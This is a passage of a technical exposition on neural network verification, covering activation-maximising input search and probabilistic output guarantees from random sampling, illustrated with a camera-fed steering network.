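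Some uses need a good input but no numerical result. For example, researchers sometimes look for inputs that strongly activate a hidden neuron to get a sense of what it responds to. Strong and colleagues note that earlier work did this with local optimizers, and they knew of no attempt to use global ones. A local optimum still shows one kind of input that activates the neuron, though another kind might activate it more.

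### Guarantees from random sampling

Some safety requirements limit how often an output is too high rather than how high it can get. Random sampling can provide such a guarantee without an upper bound. The probability that N independent samples all miss a share p of the region is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 5% for p = 0.1% and N = 3,000. The user can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of inputs give an output above the highest output among the 3,000 samples.

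The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs. On the small network, only 0.1% of inputs give an output above 2.991, so the best of 3,000 samples will probably be close to the maximum of 3. On the network that adds up 20 copies of the small one, 0.1% of inputs give an output above about 34, but the maximum is 60. The guarantee holds for both networks, even though the best sample on the larger one is likely to be far below the maximum.

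Whether it is enough for a network to stay within its limit on 99.9% of inputs depends on where the inputs come from and how many there are. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces 108,000 per hour. If a steering network exceeds its limit on 0.1% of them, that is 108 images per hour. Showing with 95% confidence that the average is at most one per hour would take about 324,000 samples, if none of the outputs exceeded the limit. Running that many samples through a network like the 800-ReLU digit classifier would take about 20 billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do in seconds.

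The samples must also follow the same distribution as the disturbances the camera will encounter. Uniform noise on each pixel may be a poor model of fog or low sun, which change many pixels together. If an attacker could alter the images, even a perfect noise model would not help, because the attacker could pick one of the rare inputs that sampling missed.
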